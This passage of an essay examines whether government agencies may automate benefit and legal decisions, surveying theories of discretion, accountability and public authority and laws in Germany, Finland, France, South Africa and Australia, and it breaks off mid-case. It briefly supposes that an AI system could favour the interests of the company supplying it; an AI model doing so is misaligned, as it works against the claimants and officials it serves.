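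They suspect that even "indifferent" may be too kind a description, since a system could favour the interests of the company that supplies it. They also object to picturing AI as a set of identical officials replacing human ones. They think the real danger is that an agency will keep too few people, with too little autonomy, to absorb a crisis or remember how things work. In their view, giving copies of a model different personalities would not help, because whoever controls the system can change those personalities at any time.

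### The cost of discretion to claimants

Claimants may have little reason to welcome caseworkers with different outlooks. Suppose 1,000 people have equally good excuses for reporting late, and two caseworkers decide 500 cases each. One accepts 80 per cent of the excuses and the other 40 per cent. If the lenient caseworker had decided every case, 200 more people would have kept their money. They lost it because their files went to the strict caseworker. That caseworker may also be strict mainly with immigrants, and an immigrant whose case she decides would much prefer a machine that did not take immigrant status into account.

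Bell regards keeping front-line officials consistent with policy and with one another as the critical internal problem for a bureaucracy. Written rules reduce the inconsistency, but they catch some harmless cases and miss some harmful ones. Bell thinks machine learning is attractive because it can take far more factors into account than a written rule can, so it could treat people consistently while fitting decisions more closely to their circumstances.

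This is a strong reply to defenders of discretion as it exists in most offices. Caseworkers' different outlooks don't help a claimant if each caseworker decides alone and nobody compares the results. She is treated unequally without the mutual correction that was supposed to justify it. Zacka's argument supports discretion only where colleagues, supervisors and tribunals can use disagreements to find mistakes.

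Software can help with this without making the decisions. The US Social Security Administration's Insight program points out errors in draft disability decisions, such as citations of regulations that do not exist. It also identifies judges whose decisions are unusual and policies that need clarifying. A benefits agency could use similar software to find that one caseworker accepts half as many excuses as another, and then ask them why. The stricter one may be prejudiced, or may have noticed that a forged letter is circulating.

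Making an algorithm's answers binding would end the disagreement between caseworkers, but it would not remove discretion from the agency. Schmitz and Bryson note that discretion tends to move to a small number of designers and data analysts. Bell warns that senior officials may feel even less able to supervise data scientists than caseworkers. The 1,000 claimants in the example would all face the same standard, which is a real gain. But if the analyst who set it was too strict, all of them would suffer, and no caseworker could decide otherwise.

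### Where responsibility goes

Nobody involved in the amputee's assessment had to feel responsible for the result. The assessor answered the question truthfully, the software company could say that it had built what the state ordered, and the officials did not know how the system worked. Schmitz and Bryson call such a gap in responsibility an "ethics sink" when people overlook it because they treat the AI system as the responsible party.

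Schmitz and Bryson argue that such gaps result from choices made by the people who design the technology and the agency around it, and that AI does not have to create them. They start from Weber's bureaucracy, in which officials give up much of their freedom to act on their own convictions and in return carry little blame for decisions that comply with the rules. This is acceptable only because responsibility passes up a chain that ends with elected politicians. Schmitz and Bryson mostly use "legitimacy" to mean an agency's faithful and accountable implementation of the legislature's will, which is close to institutional legitimacy on a democratic theory.

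This kind of chain depends on people who respond to penalties. An official fears losing her job or her liberty, and her superiors can rely on that. An AI system can respond to incentives, but its operators can easily switch off that response, erase the system's memory or replace the system. Shutting down a faulty system protects the public, but Schmitz and Bryson think this no more punishes the system than swatting a fly holds the fly responsible. They also warn against systems that seem human, because people may blame the system instead of the official who chose it.

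They recommend three conditions for using AI in a bureaucracy:

1. The agency must keep clear and just lines of human accountability for every decision that AI affects.
2. The people using a system must be able to verify that its outputs are correct and appropriate.
3. The agency should use AI only where it harms neither faithful implementation of the law nor stewardship, meaning the public service's long-term ability to act for the public good.

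The word "just" in the first condition matters because Schmitz and Bryson require that anyone the agency holds responsible have discretion as well as something to lose. They borrow Madeleine Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system she could not control, as the front of a car takes the force of a crash. In Arkansas, their requirement would have meant an official who had the power to change the amputee's hours and answered for not doing so. Putting the assessor's name on the decision would not have been enough.

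Officials can meet the second condition without understanding a model's internal workings. If a system highlights where two documents disagree, a person can read the documents and see whether it is right. Schmitz and Bryson claim that such a check is always possible as long as bureaucracies take in laws and produce results that people can read. That seems too strong, because a caseworker can confirm that two payslips differ but cannot look at a fraud score of 0.93 and see that it ought to be 0.4. When a system judges whether an excuse was good enough, she can check it only by judging the excuse herself, and then the agency saves much less work. The recruiters in Buijsman's example could also have checked the system's advice, but they mostly put in less effort.

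The criticism does not refute their main claim, because an agency that cannot check a system can decide not to buy it. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) adds that an organization has a reason to find out how a system decides if it must disclose this. An agency that never has to explain its score can more easily keep using it without understanding it.

The third condition involves a trade-off, since software that carries out new laws faster may also make an agency less stable. Schmitz and Bryson expect this trade-off to rarely matter in practice, because most public bodies are inefficient enough to improve in one respect without getting worse in the other. Even if that is true, a particular change, such as buying a scoring system and dismissing half the caseworkers, may not be an improvement of this kind.

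### Officials who can refuse

Stewardship includes the ability to resist a bad order. Michael Livermore, a law professor at the University of Virginia, makes this point central to *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance*, published in The Regulatory Review in December 2025. He argues that liberal democracies depend on friction. Officials argue with their superiors, ask for justifications and delay decisions they oppose, which protects people against hasty or tyrannical uses of power. Better algorithms would not preserve this protection, because a perfectly efficient system would remove the friction entirely.

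Much of the argument's strength comes from the number of people who must cooperate. Suppose a minister wants to illegally stop payments to 100,000 members of an unpopular minority. If caseworkers decide claims, several hundred of them have to cooperate. Some will ask for the order in writing, some will consult a lawyer or a journalist, and a few will refuse. If the decisions are automated, the minister may need only one engineer willing to change a setting.

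Livermore uses the word "algocracy" more narrowly than Danaher, for algorithms that support administration by real human institutions. He calls a system without places for internal resistance an "algoarchy". Keeping a human in the loop is not enough to prevent an algoarchy, because isolated workers who just click "approve" offer no resistance. To resist, officials need colleagues to argue with and a real chance of changing the outcome.

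Like human officials, many language models decline some requests, although Livermore writes that an algorithm "will always salute sharply". Such refusals could stop a careless official, but they offer much less protection against a determined government, which can switch to another model or have the first one retrained. Dismissing hundreds of caseworkers takes longer and attracts more attention, and some of them will sue.

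A more serious difficulty is that officials can also resist good orders. If parliament votes to extend income support to refugees, a caseworker who disapproves may lose their files or demand needless documents. Livermore accepts resistance even to an elected legislature, but on a democratic theory of authority, an official who blocks a lawful policy puts her own judgement above the voters'. The ability to resist orders also protected the corrupt procurement officials whom Albania hopes to bypass by letting an AI avatar select suppliers for contracts worth more than $1 billion a year. Livermore considers automation more defensible in procurement, though he notes that contracts can also help bring new communities into political life, and that an algorithm may not be able to distinguish this from favouritism.

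The argument is most convincing for a limited kind of resistance, in which officials may question an order, record their objections, ask for its legal basis and refuse to do what is clearly unlawful. They do not need a general veto over policies they dislike. Even weak resistance can be useful. The acting chair of the National Endowment for the Humanities gave way over the cancelled grants, but his emailed objection later helped the judge establish who had really made the decision.

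Schmitz and Bryson are much more favourable to automation but share part of this worry. A well-organised bureaucracy already lets a harmful government change course quickly, and AI could tighten control over its staff. They suggest testing whether a new government or an invading force could rapidly turn a system against the public. It would be sensible for the benefits agency to require several officials from different offices to approve any change that stops many payments.

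### Which tasks consist of discretion

Some tasks involve no discretion, so automating them removes none. When a statute raises every pension by 3 per cent, two conscientious officials with the same file must reach the same figure. The only special claim a pensioner can have is to get a wrong record corrected. An official can still refuse to carry out an unlawful increase or cut when the agency sets the rate, and she does not need to calculate each pension by hand to do so.

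Other tasks lost most of their discretion before they were automated. Bell explains that the US Social Security Administration set up a rigid five-step process for disability benefits, rather than relying on an official's broad judgement of who deserves support. The last step, which decides whether the claimant could find work, uses a grid that gives a yes or no for each combination of age, education and capacity for exertion. The claimant loses nothing more if software looks up the answer, and an objection that the grid is too crude is an objection to the rule rather than to the software. However, somebody still has to judge how much exertion the claimant is capable of, and automating that judgement would remove discretion that the grid left in place.

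The same agency can therefore have tasks of very different kinds, sometimes within a single claim.

| Task | What remains to judge | A suitable role for software |
|---|---|---|
| Raising pensions by a fixed rate | Nothing, if the records are right | Making the decision, with corrections on request |
| Looking up a result in the disability grid | Nothing, once an official has settled the facts | Giving the answer |
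| Choosing which claims to review | Which errors matter most and where to look for them | Ranking claims, with staff making the later decisions |
| Deciding how much home care someone needs | How a disability affects this person's daily life | Suggesting hours that an official can change |
| Deciding whether an excuse was a "good reason" | Almost everything | Collecting evidence and comparing caseworkers' decisions |
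| Setting the threshold for stopping payments | How bad each kind of mistake is | Estimating how many people each option would affect |

The last three consist largely of discretion, as does much of criminal sentencing. Livermore points out that prosecutors there can respond to public demands for leniency or severity as community norms change. Some legislatures draw a similar line and forbid full automation where officials have discretion. Parliament could move that line by replacing "good reason" with a list that includes any hospital stay of a week or more. Software could then accept the claimant's three weeks in hospital without a caseworker's help. A claimant who reported late because she was nursing her dying mother at home would still need someone with the power to consider her reason.

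## Whether a machine can decide in the public's name

Suppose the benefits agency acquires a system that can consider unusual excuses, such as that of the claimant who was nursing her dying mother. It reads her letter, applies the rules to it and truthfully explains its decision, and it makes fewer mistakes than the caseworkers. Most objections to automation would then no longer apply. Some legal theorists would still object, because they hold that certain decisions count as the public's own only if public officials make them. On this view, the agency is entitled to decide only if its officials make the decision. Automating the decision therefore casts doubt on the agency's legitimacy as well as on the permissibility of automation.

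### Acting for people and acting in their name

In *Reclaiming the Public*, Dorfman and Harel distinguish acting for people from acting in their name. A charity that feeds a hungry family acts for it. A government can also act for its citizens by ruling them well, but Dorfman and Harel regard a government that does only this as a kind of tyranny. When a government acts in its citizens' name, its decisions are in some sense theirs, and they are bound by rules of their own making.

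Alexander Volokh (2026), in *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?*, explains that to act in citizens' name, officials must defer to citizens' judgements over their own, and the decision must be attributable to citizens, so that they share responsibility for it. A citizen therefore cannot treat what her government does as none of her business, though she is not guilty of all of it. If the agency unjustly cuts off a family's benefits, other citizens have a reason to protest that they would lack if a burglar had taken the money.

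Deferring to the public is difficult where a rule leaves officials discretion, as the phrase "good reason" does. Dorfman and Harel therefore set two conditions for being a public official. She must belong to a community of practice, whose members work out together what the public interest requires. The practice must also have an "integrative" form, meaning that politicians can guide it, intervene in it and change its norms. A caseworker meets both conditions if she discusses carers with her colleagues and her office changes its approach when the minister asks it to. A stranger with the same statute and equally good judgement meets neither, so his decision would be only his own, even if it matched hers.

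Citizens disagree about what carers deserve and much else. Dorfman and Harel reply that representation only has to be good enough, that an authority can represent people overall without doing so in every decision, and that people who disagree about results may agree about procedures. Volokh doubts that this makes citizens authors of anything. He argues that if a friend studies his tastes and buys him a present, the friend still chose it, and that deferring to millions of people who disagree is much harder. This is a good objection to calling citizens "authors", but they may still have a looser connection to officials' decisions, since they can at least influence and remove the politicians who guide those officials.

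### From private prisons to software

The theory grew out of an argument about prisons and mercenaries. In *The Case Against Privatization*, Dorfman and Harel argue that private guards do not carry out the state's order merely by doing exactly what it requires. Punishment condemns a crime on the community's behalf, and they think a company cannot express that condemnation, however well it runs the prison. They call goods such as punishment inherently public, and their other main example is a war of self-defence.

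Israel's Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion in 2009, when it struck down a law that allowed private prisons. It held that imprisonment by a company with economic motives violated prisoners' rights even if the company treated them as a public prison would. Volokh objects that the court compared an ideal of public service with an assumption about the nature of business, when conscientious former prison officers may run a private prison and a public guard may care only about his pay.

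A later article, *Against Privatization as Such* (Dorfman and Harel 2015), extends their case to services that are not inherently public. A contractor has an area of discretion in which it may pursue its own aims and politicians may not interfere. Citizens lose some influence over what happens there, and with it some of their shared responsibility. This loss counts against privatizing a service but does not rule it out, and governments can easily miss it when they assess one contract at a time. The legal philosopher John Gardner thought this gradual change in government was the real danger, and he saw little use in a conceptual barrier that marked some tasks as essentially public. Jotwell, a website that reviews legal scholarship, reports his criticism of the earlier article at length.

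*Automation as Privatization*, an unpublished manuscript by Harel, Gadi Perl and Noam Kolt on which the book draws, applies these ideas to software. Like a contractor, a system can conform to the state's instructions without taking part in the practice through which officials and politicians settle what those instructions mean. But a contractor has its own interests and can enforce its contract against the state, whereas software that the agency owns has no contract to enforce. Part of the case against privatisation therefore applies to the agency's supplier but not to the system itself.

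### The argument against automated decisions

Applied to automation, the book's theory supports the following argument:

1. Some decisions are legitimate, or achieve their purpose, only if someone makes them in the citizens' name.
2. To decide in the citizens' name, a decision-maker must defer to their perspective, so that the decision is attributable to them.
3. Where a task requires judgement, a decision-maker can defer in this way only by taking part in a community of practice that is open to political guidance.
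4. An AI system that replaces officials does not take part in such a community.
5. So an AI system cannot make these decisions in officials' place.

The argument applies no matter how accurate the system is. It also applies even if the system explains its decisions perfectly, because an outsider can explain his decisions too.

In their chapter *Why Not Artificial Intelligence?*, Dorfman and Harel (2024) argue that people must be able to discuss and debate a decision openly for it to count as made in their name. This requires transparency, "particitability" (apparently, openness to participation) and challengeability. They hold that AI algorithms often fail to meet these conditions, or to meet them sufficiently, for structural reasons that will not disappear as the technology matures. In their view, extensive use of AI would therefore distance the public from decisions and undermine its authorship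 of them.

This version is easier to defend but proves less. If algorithms only "often" fail, some might pass, and the argument becomes a demanding version of the case for publicity. To show that no system can replace an official, Dorfman and Harel need the fourth premise to hold for every system an agency could build.

### Administration as a shared practice

Frost (2024), in *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making*, gives a fuller account of what such a community does. Frost starts by asking how unelected officials can have democratic legitimacy, which is a question about institutions. Frost draws the answer from neo-republicanism, the theory that people are free if nobody has unchecked power over them. Officials can exercise power without dominating people if their decisions follow the public's own view of its interests.

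Officials have to work out a public view by arguing with one another and with elected politicians, because the public has no single view they could look up. Much of what they rely on is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing a job and cannot fully write down. Officials can also help to improve the rules they apply. If caseworkers notice that many carers report changes late, they can tell ministers, who may change the rule. An agency that only carried out its instructions could not do this.

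Frost thinks machine learning models are poor participants in this practice because they sort people by patterns in data instead of arguing about what matters. In 2013, Dutch authorities introduced a partly self-learning model to detect fraud in childcare benefits. A high risk score led to immediate suspension of a family's payments, and a low one led to automatic approval. Officials reviewed the highest-risk applications by hand, but nobody told them why the model had flagged those applications. Critics mostly attacked the model for treating foreign nationality as a risk. Frost adds that the model determined whose payments to suspend without any debate among officials, although that question has no single right answer. Officials who review files without knowing why they were flagged may also lose expertise, and then have less to contribute to decisions that don't involve the model.

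According to Frost, these problems would probably persist even if engineers overcame bias and opacity. The article does not fully support that claim, because Frost also argues that opacity is what prevents a model's outputs from becoming a proper part of officials' discussions. Suppose the Dutch officials had known why the model flagged each family and had met monthly with ministers to revise its criteria. Much of the exchange that Frost values would then have taken place. Frost could answer that officials who no longer decide cases will soon have little to say at such meetings. That is plausible, but it is a prediction about how people lose skills, and an agency could guard against that loss by having staff decide some cases themselves.

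### A judge who answers for the decision

In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, Tasioulas asks what individuals lose when AI tools replace judges, so his question is mainly about the permissibility of automation. He understands the rule of law narrowly, as a set of formal requirements, such as that laws be clear and stable and that officials apply the laws they announce. He deliberately chooses an ideal that seems to favour machines, since they appear to be good at applying rules consistently.

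The legal scholar Eugene Volokh argues that an AI judge would be acceptable if its opinions persuaded a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as human judges' opinions do. Tasioulas replies that how a judge reaches a decision also matters. He borrows a comparison from Plato's *Laws*, in which one doctor treats slaves by trial and error and explains nothing, while another treats free citizens, learns from them, and prescribes only after persuading them. Even if both doctors cured their patients, only the second would have treated them as people who can reason.

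Besides explanation, Tasioulas thinks litigants are owed answerability. A human judge commits herself to the law, to applying it faithfully, and to her decision as the one the law requires. She could have refused any of these commitments, so the litigant can hold her to account for them. He thinks people value this even when they lose, which is one reason they want their day in court. He also values the reciprocity between judge and citizen, who each guide their conduct by the same law and recognise that the other does too.

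As evidence, Tasioulas cites a psychologist's report that the offenders she has worked with prefer a human judge, even knowing that a human might make more errors. The report doesn't show that their preference is justified, and the psychologist herself prefers algorithmic sentencing. Tasioulas answers the objection that many human judges are opaque and unresponsive by saying that human judges could at least do better, which gives people something to hope for, though that hope may be little comfort to a defendant whose judge never read the file.

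Unlike the others, Tasioulas's account gives a litigant whom nobody answers to a complaint of her own, distinct from the one every citizen shares when the public loses authorship of a decision. He also mentions backlogs of 30 million court cases in India and 100 million in Brazil, and accepts that the benefits of automation may outweigh the loss in some areas of law. A litigant who would otherwise wait ten years for a human judge might reasonably choose the machine.

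### Officials who adopt the output

An agency could answer all three accounts by having its officials adopt the system's decisions as their own. Judge McMahon took roughly this view when she treated ChatGPT's classifications of humanities grants as the government's own. But she was holding the government responsible for a wrong, and people can be responsible for things they did not decide. For example, a dog's owner has to pay for the sheep it kills, even though he did not decide to kill them.

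Adoption means more if an official actually considers the case. A minister's speech is hers even if an aide drafted it, provided she read it and agreed. Likewise, a caseworker who studies the carer's letter and the system's draft can make the decision her own. If she approves 300 drafts a day, she is only lending her name to them. Perl, in *Beyond the Human in the Loop*, argues that this kind of human oversight does not adequately protect fundamental rights. (Whether a signature satisfies the law is a separate matter.)

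Another version of the objection is that people always answer for an automated system, since somebody chose to use it and selected its data. Tasioulas calls this point vitally important, but he distinguishes answering to everyone for a system's design from standing behind a decision about one person. Dorfman and Harel similarly accept that citizens are responsible for the decision to privatise, for the choice of contractor and for monitoring it, but not for what the contractor decides within its own discretion.

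These replies succeed against an agency that adopts decisions in bulk, but not against one that uses drafts to help officials who have time to think. None of the three accounts gives a strong reason to forbid the second practice.

### Citizens who authorise the system

Parliament could also authorise the system directly, for example after a long debate and a referendum. If democratic authorisation entitles institutions to decide, it is hard to see what more the public could do to make the system's decisions its own.

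In Isaac Asimov's short story "Franchise", a computer called Multivac chooses a single citizen, asks him some questions and calculates from his answers and other data how the election would have gone, so nobody needs to vote. Even if the calculation is perfect, the citizens have not elected anyone, because the computer has only predicted their choice. This shows that a prediction cannot replace the vote that authorises all other public decisions, but it does not rule out voters choosing to leave benefit claims to a machine.

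Dorfman and Harel's account of independent agencies strengthens the objection. Politicians may not direct an electoral commission, so it lacks the integrative form that public practices are supposed to have. Dorfman and Harel still call it public, because the political community itself decided that keeping politicians out better serves the general interest. Volokh asks why the community could not make the same judgement about a private contractor. Dorfman and Harel answer that commissioners hold a mandate, which the community may withdraw if they misuse it, whereas a contractor holds a right against the community. Volokh replies that removing a commission's independence takes a new statute, while a contract can let the government cancel at will.

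The distinction between a mandate and a right favours automation, because a software system that the agency owns has no right to go on deciding, and parliament can withdraw permission at any time. Dorfman and Harel could say that commissioners at least deliberate with one another, as members of a community of practice. They would then have to explain why citizens may waive political guidance but not shared deliberation. They do not settle this in their discussion of independent agencies, and it seems the most serious gap in their case.

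### Fixed rules, lotteries and juries

A public decision does not always require an official to deliberate about the particular case. Nobody exercises such judgement when a statute raises every pension by a fixed rate or a council allocates its last flat by lot, yet both are clearly public decisions.

The argument can avoid this result, because its third premise concerns only tasks that require judgement. Legislators have already debated the pension increase, and anyone can check the sum. In the lottery, officials decided that the families had equal claims, and the draw involves no further judgement about who deserves the flat. The benefits agency's score is different because it settles questions that the law left open and that nobody may ever have considered.

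Opponents of automation may not expect that, under this defence, a government may use a machine to find a rule, as long as the public's representatives understand and adopt it. Suppose machine learning produces a short formula for choosing which claims to review, and parliament reads it, amends it and passes it into law. Officials or software could then apply it like any other fixed rule.

Juries are a harder case because jurors exercise a great deal of judgement, yet they are private people who serve once, and a politician who tried to guide them would be committing a crime. Volokh points out that they seem to lack both a continuing community of practice and an integrative form, though a criminal verdict is plainly an exercise of public power. Tasioulas offers a more natural explanation, that juries extend reciprocity by letting ordinary citizens judge one another. This explanation would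 also justify keeping machines off juries, but if Dorfman and Harel adopted it, they would have to accept that someone can act in the public's name without meeting their two conditions.

### A system that responds to reasons

The fourth premise, that an AI system does not take part in the practice, was easier to accept when such systems only produced scores. A current language model can read the carer's letter, answer an objection and revise its decision. The agency could also have it raise hard cases with caseworkers, record disagreements and follow new guidance from the minister. It would then no longer be obvious that the system takes no part in the practice.

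Dorfman and Harel define officials by what they do, so they cannot exclude an automated system just because it is not a government employee. They allow that a private firm's staff could count as public officials if they joined the practice and deferred to the state in everything concerning the task, but they call this case "fantastic" because the firm would have to abandon its own purposes. Volokh answers that firms will accept almost any degree of control if the government pays enough. A system that the agency runs itself may have no commercial purpose to abandon, though its training could have given it unwanted tendencies. Dorfman and Harel would probably still reject the system, since they claim that firms fail to qualify for structural reasons, but they would need to identify a structural feature that every system has and no official has.

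Legal doctrine may set a similar test. Bateman (2019), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and Legality*, argues that public law assumes a decision-maker with the cognitive capacity to understand complex legal texts and respond to changing circumstances. Software might pass that test later even if it failed in 2019. Frost's objections also apply more to a model that finds patterns in records than to one that can discuss a case in ordinary language, although Frost concludes that publicness is "deeply *human*".

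Tasioulas has a firmer basis for excluding machines. A system that writes "I stand by this decision" may not have committed itself to anything. He thinks AI cannot step back from its goals and judge whether they are worth pursuing. He says the same of the future systems described by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which could be extremely intelligent and still pursue whatever goal they were given, such as making paper clips. But in a footnote Tasioulas asks why a truly superintelligent system would not recognise objective values. If one did, and acted on them, his objection about answerability would largely disappear.

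Such a system would still not be a fellow citizen. Tasioulas describes reciprocity as holding both between human beings and between members of a political community, and a machine might belong to neither group. Yet some Pacific island states appoint foreign judges whose judgments still count as the state's own, so citizenship cannot be essential. The three accounts do not settle whether being human is valuable in itself here, or matters only because humans have so far been the only ones able to reason and answer for what they do.

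### Punishment, benefits and parking permits

Dorfman and Harel's book describes AI as impermissible for "certain" policies and decisions, but they do not claim that officials must make every decision personally. Their strict argument applies only to inherently public goods. They give no complete list of these goods and say that each needs separate examination.

Criminal sentencing is the strongest candidate for an inherently public task, because a sentence is supposed to express the community's condemnation. But this argument depends on a disputed theory of punishment. Someone who thinks prison exists only to deter crime will not care who pronounces a sentence as long as it deters. The use of force does not make a task inherently public either. As Volokh notes, the law lets landowners repel trespassers and shopkeepers detain suspected thieves, and most people do not think only officials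 should have these powers.

A parking permit is at the other extreme. Its purpose is to let a resident park, and it does this equally well whoever issued it. Benefit payments are mostly similar, since the money buys the same food. But a finding of fraud is an accusation of wrongdoing, which makes it closer to a verdict. If the strict argument is sound, the agency could perhaps let software approve claims and correct amounts, but an official would have to decide whether to accuse anyone of fraud.

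The weaker argument, about the gradual loss of shared responsibility, applies even to parking permits. Suppose a city automates permits, then fines, school places and housing applications. Each step may be sensible, but after ten years residents have hardly any officials to complain to, and councillors hear much less about what goes wrong. Frost's account supports the same worry, because the culture that officials develop shapes routine decisions as well as important ones.

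Whether automation has this effect depends on the facts. Volokh imagines private prisons that attract so much scrutiny that citizens become more involved with them than they were with public ones. Something like this happened when people protested against the British A-level algorithm. Automating permits could also give officials more time for residents with unusual problems. The weaker argument is therefore not much of a reason to issue parking permits by hand, but it is a reason for the city to track how much it has automated in total and whether residents can still reach someone able to change a decision.

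## What the law requires before an agency may automate

Lawmakers and judges have had to decide when agencies may automate decisions, even though there is no agreement on whether a machine can decide in the public's name. Their rules tend to combine two tests. The test of authority is whether the law lets this body decide this kind of matter by machine, which is the legal counterpart of the question about institutional legitimacy. The test of procedure concerns what somebody must judge to make the decision and how the person affected can challenge it, which corresponds to the permissibility of automation. A decision that passes both tests is lawful but may still be wrong, since a parliament can authorise a bad procedure.

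### Germany's ban on automated discretion

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed authorities to fully automate administrative acts, which are formal decisions in particular cases, since 1 January 2017 (Ludwigs and Velling). A legal provision must permit the automation, and the authority must have neither discretion nor a margin of judgement (Lexmea, *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*).

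Section 35a does not itself authorise automation, so a German agency that already has the power to decide a matter needs a further permission, from another provision, before software may decide it. For example, Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* lets regional broadcasters issue licence fee notices automatically. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, explain that the legislator, not the administration, was to choose which procedures are suitable.

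The ban on discretion limits which decisions an agency may automate. German lawyers distinguish discretion, which is a choice between lawful outcomes, from a margin of judgement, which is leeway in deciding whether the conditions for an outcome are met. A margin of judgement exists only where courts hold back from fully reviewing the official's answer. A vague phrase such as "prevailing public interest" can therefore fall outside both categories if a court may review the result in full, even when applying it requires difficult weighing. Some scholars would bar machines from applying such phrases too, but Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer find no support for that reading in the section's legislative history. A rule excusing late reports for "good reason" could also fall outside both categories. Software might then be allowed to judge a claimant's excuse, although most people would call that a matter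 of discretion.

A German benefits agency would come under a separate social code, which permits full automation unless there is a reason for officials to handle the individual case. This wording adapts better as technology improves, but someone at the agency has to decide what counts as such a reason. German law also requires authorities to consider relevant facts that a person supplies, even if the automated process would have missed them. A system that could not read a claimant's hospital letter would have to pass it to someone who could. It is simpler for taxpayers, who can ask for an official in a special section of the tax return.

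When an authority automates a decision without the permission section 35a requires, scholars tend to consider the decision unlawful but not void, and a court may be able to disregard the fault as one of form. When software exercises discretion, the decision also has a flaw of substance and may be void. Lack of permission is therefore the less serious fault, which is surprising if one expects authority to matter most. This ranking makes sense where the authority was entitled to decide the matter and lacked only permission to use a machine. It would make less sense if a body with no power over the matter had set up the system.

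Authorities have barely used fully automated decisions so far, and the few examples include licence fee notices and vehicle registration. Bavaria's law of 2022 drops the restrictions in section 35a on what agencies may automate. It instead requires regular checks that the algorithms are appropriate, objective and cost-effective, and obliges authorities to offer advice and hearings offline.

### Finland's rules written in advance

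Finland gave its authorities a general power to automate, so they do not need a new provision for every type of decision. The law, whose official Swedish text is *Lag om ändring av förvaltningslagen* (Finlands författningssamling, 2023), took effect on 1 May 2023. It lets an authority decide a case automatically if nothing in the case requires individual judgement, or if an official has already made the judgements it requires. For example, a caseworker could decide that nursing a dying mother was a good reason for reporting late, and software could then decide the case.

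Automated decisions must follow processing rules based on the law and on the authority's prior consideration. KEHA Centre's *Automated decision-making* (2024), in which a Finnish employment body explains its decision to automate statements on unemployment benefit, reports that, according to the government's bill, a natural person draws up these rules beforehand. The rules specify which facts matter and when a case must go to an official. The bill also allows automation where a statute leaves much room for interpretation, provided the authority has an established practice of deciding similar cases in the same way.

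That last permission is broad. If caseworkers have always accepted a hospital stay of over a week as a good reason, software may accept it too, and claimants get a quicker answer. But the permission also covers a practice of always rejecting family illness as a reason, and automating that practice removes the officials most likely to notice that it has become unfair.

The Finnish act deals with that risk mainly through review. Individuals must be able to ask the authority, free of charge, to reconsider every part of an automated decision, and a person must decide that request. The authority may withhold this right only when it grants a claim that affects nobody else. It must also tell people that it automated the decision and where to find its published decision to introduce the system.

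KEHA Centre programs rules into its system and uses no learning AI. It can show which rules decided a case for at least five years afterwards. Traficom, the transport agency, also does not use learning AI in automated decisions, and Finnish Customs does not automate sanctions. A fraud score would fit badly with this approach. Officials might adopt the finished formula as one of their rules, but deciding whether a particular claimant was paid improperly would still often require individual judgement, which a score does not provide.

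### The French limit on algorithms that revise themselves

France's Constitutional Council reviews statutes before they take effect. In decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018, it considered a law allowing fully automated administrative decisions. The challengers argued that agencies would give up their power to assess individual situations. They also argued that self-learning algorithms would make rules that only the government may make, and that nobody could know those rules in advance.

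The council upheld the law on a narrow reading. Agencies could use an algorithm only to apply rules and criteria that the body responsible for the system had defined beforehand, so the law transferred no rule-making power. That body also had to keep control of the system and its development, so that it could explain to the person concerned, in detail and intelligibly, how the system had handled the case. An algorithm that could revise its own rules without the responsible body's control and approval therefore could not be the sole basis for a decision.

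This restriction is narrower than a ban on machine learning. If an agency trains a model once and then leaves it unchanged, the model does not revise its own rules, and the agency could approve each later version before using it. The duty to explain still applies, and an agency would breach it if it could not explain why a claim scored 0.93.

The council relied on several other safeguards. The decision must state that an algorithm produced it, and the agency must describe the system's main features on request. If the agency cannot do so without revealing a protected secret, it may not decide by algorithm alone. This rule would presumably apply to an agency that wanted to hide its fraud criteria. An official hearing an administrative appeal may not rely solely on the algorithm, and a court can demand details of how it works. Fully automated decisions may not use sensitive data, including health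 data, which alone would rule out a fully automated assessment of home care like the one in Arkansas.

| Condition | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Germany: a legal provision permits automation of this type of decision | Authority |
| Germany: the authority has no discretion or margin of judgement | Permissibility |
| Finland: the authority draws up the processing rules in advance | Both, since officials keep control of policy and the rules are known before anyone applies them |
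| Finland: officials make any individual judgements | Permissibility |
| Finland: people receive notice and can have a person reconsider the decision | Permissibility |
| France: the responsible body defines the rules and approves any revision | Mainly authority |
| France: the agency can explain the decision, a person hears appeals, and the system uses no sensitive data | Permissibility |

### A clear rule that excluded people in need

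South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant had a legal basis for automation and a rule that needed no discretion. The grant pays 370 rand (about $23) a month, roughly half of Statistics South Africa's food poverty line, to people with no income and no other grant. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley writes that 2022 regulations required people to apply online, authorised automated checks of bank accounts and government databases, and in many cases treated the result as final.

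The checks counted any deposit as income, including loans and money the applicant had received for somebody else. The government put the target group at 18.3 million people, but about 16 million received the grant at first, and 5.6 million did by 2022. Applications and appeals were both online only, so people without internet access needed help to do either.

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants took the government to court. In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those authorising the bank and database checks. It found that the online-only process affected the constitutional rights to equality and social security. The government appealed, and as of 24 August 2026 the Supreme Court of Appeal had not yet heard the case.

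The ruling concerns both questions. The minister's regulations could not authorise a process that the constitution forbids, so the agency lost part of its legal authority. But the process was unconstitutional because of how it treated applicants. The case also shows that a ban on automated discretion can achieve little by itself. Software can apply the rule "any deposit is income" without exercising judgement, so such a ban would not stop it, even though the lack of judgement was the problem. Gaffley notes that the case does not make automated decisions inherently unlawful. Asking applicants to explain a deposit before rejecting them would have avoided one of the process's worst faults.

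### Whether an unread letter is a decision

All these rules assume that an automated output can be a decision. The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) cast doubt on that. In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about $1.16 million, including about $335,000 in interest, which his accountant asked the office to waive. An officer discussed the debt with Pintarich and the accountant, entered some details into a template and had the resulting letter sent without reading it.

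According to the letter, the tax office would accept a "payout figure" of $839,115.43, including interest, if Pintarich paid by 30 January 2015. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed money from his bank and paid in full. The tax office later called the letter a mistake, and in 2016 it waived only a very small part of the interest. Pintarich argued that it had already waived the rest and could not decide again.

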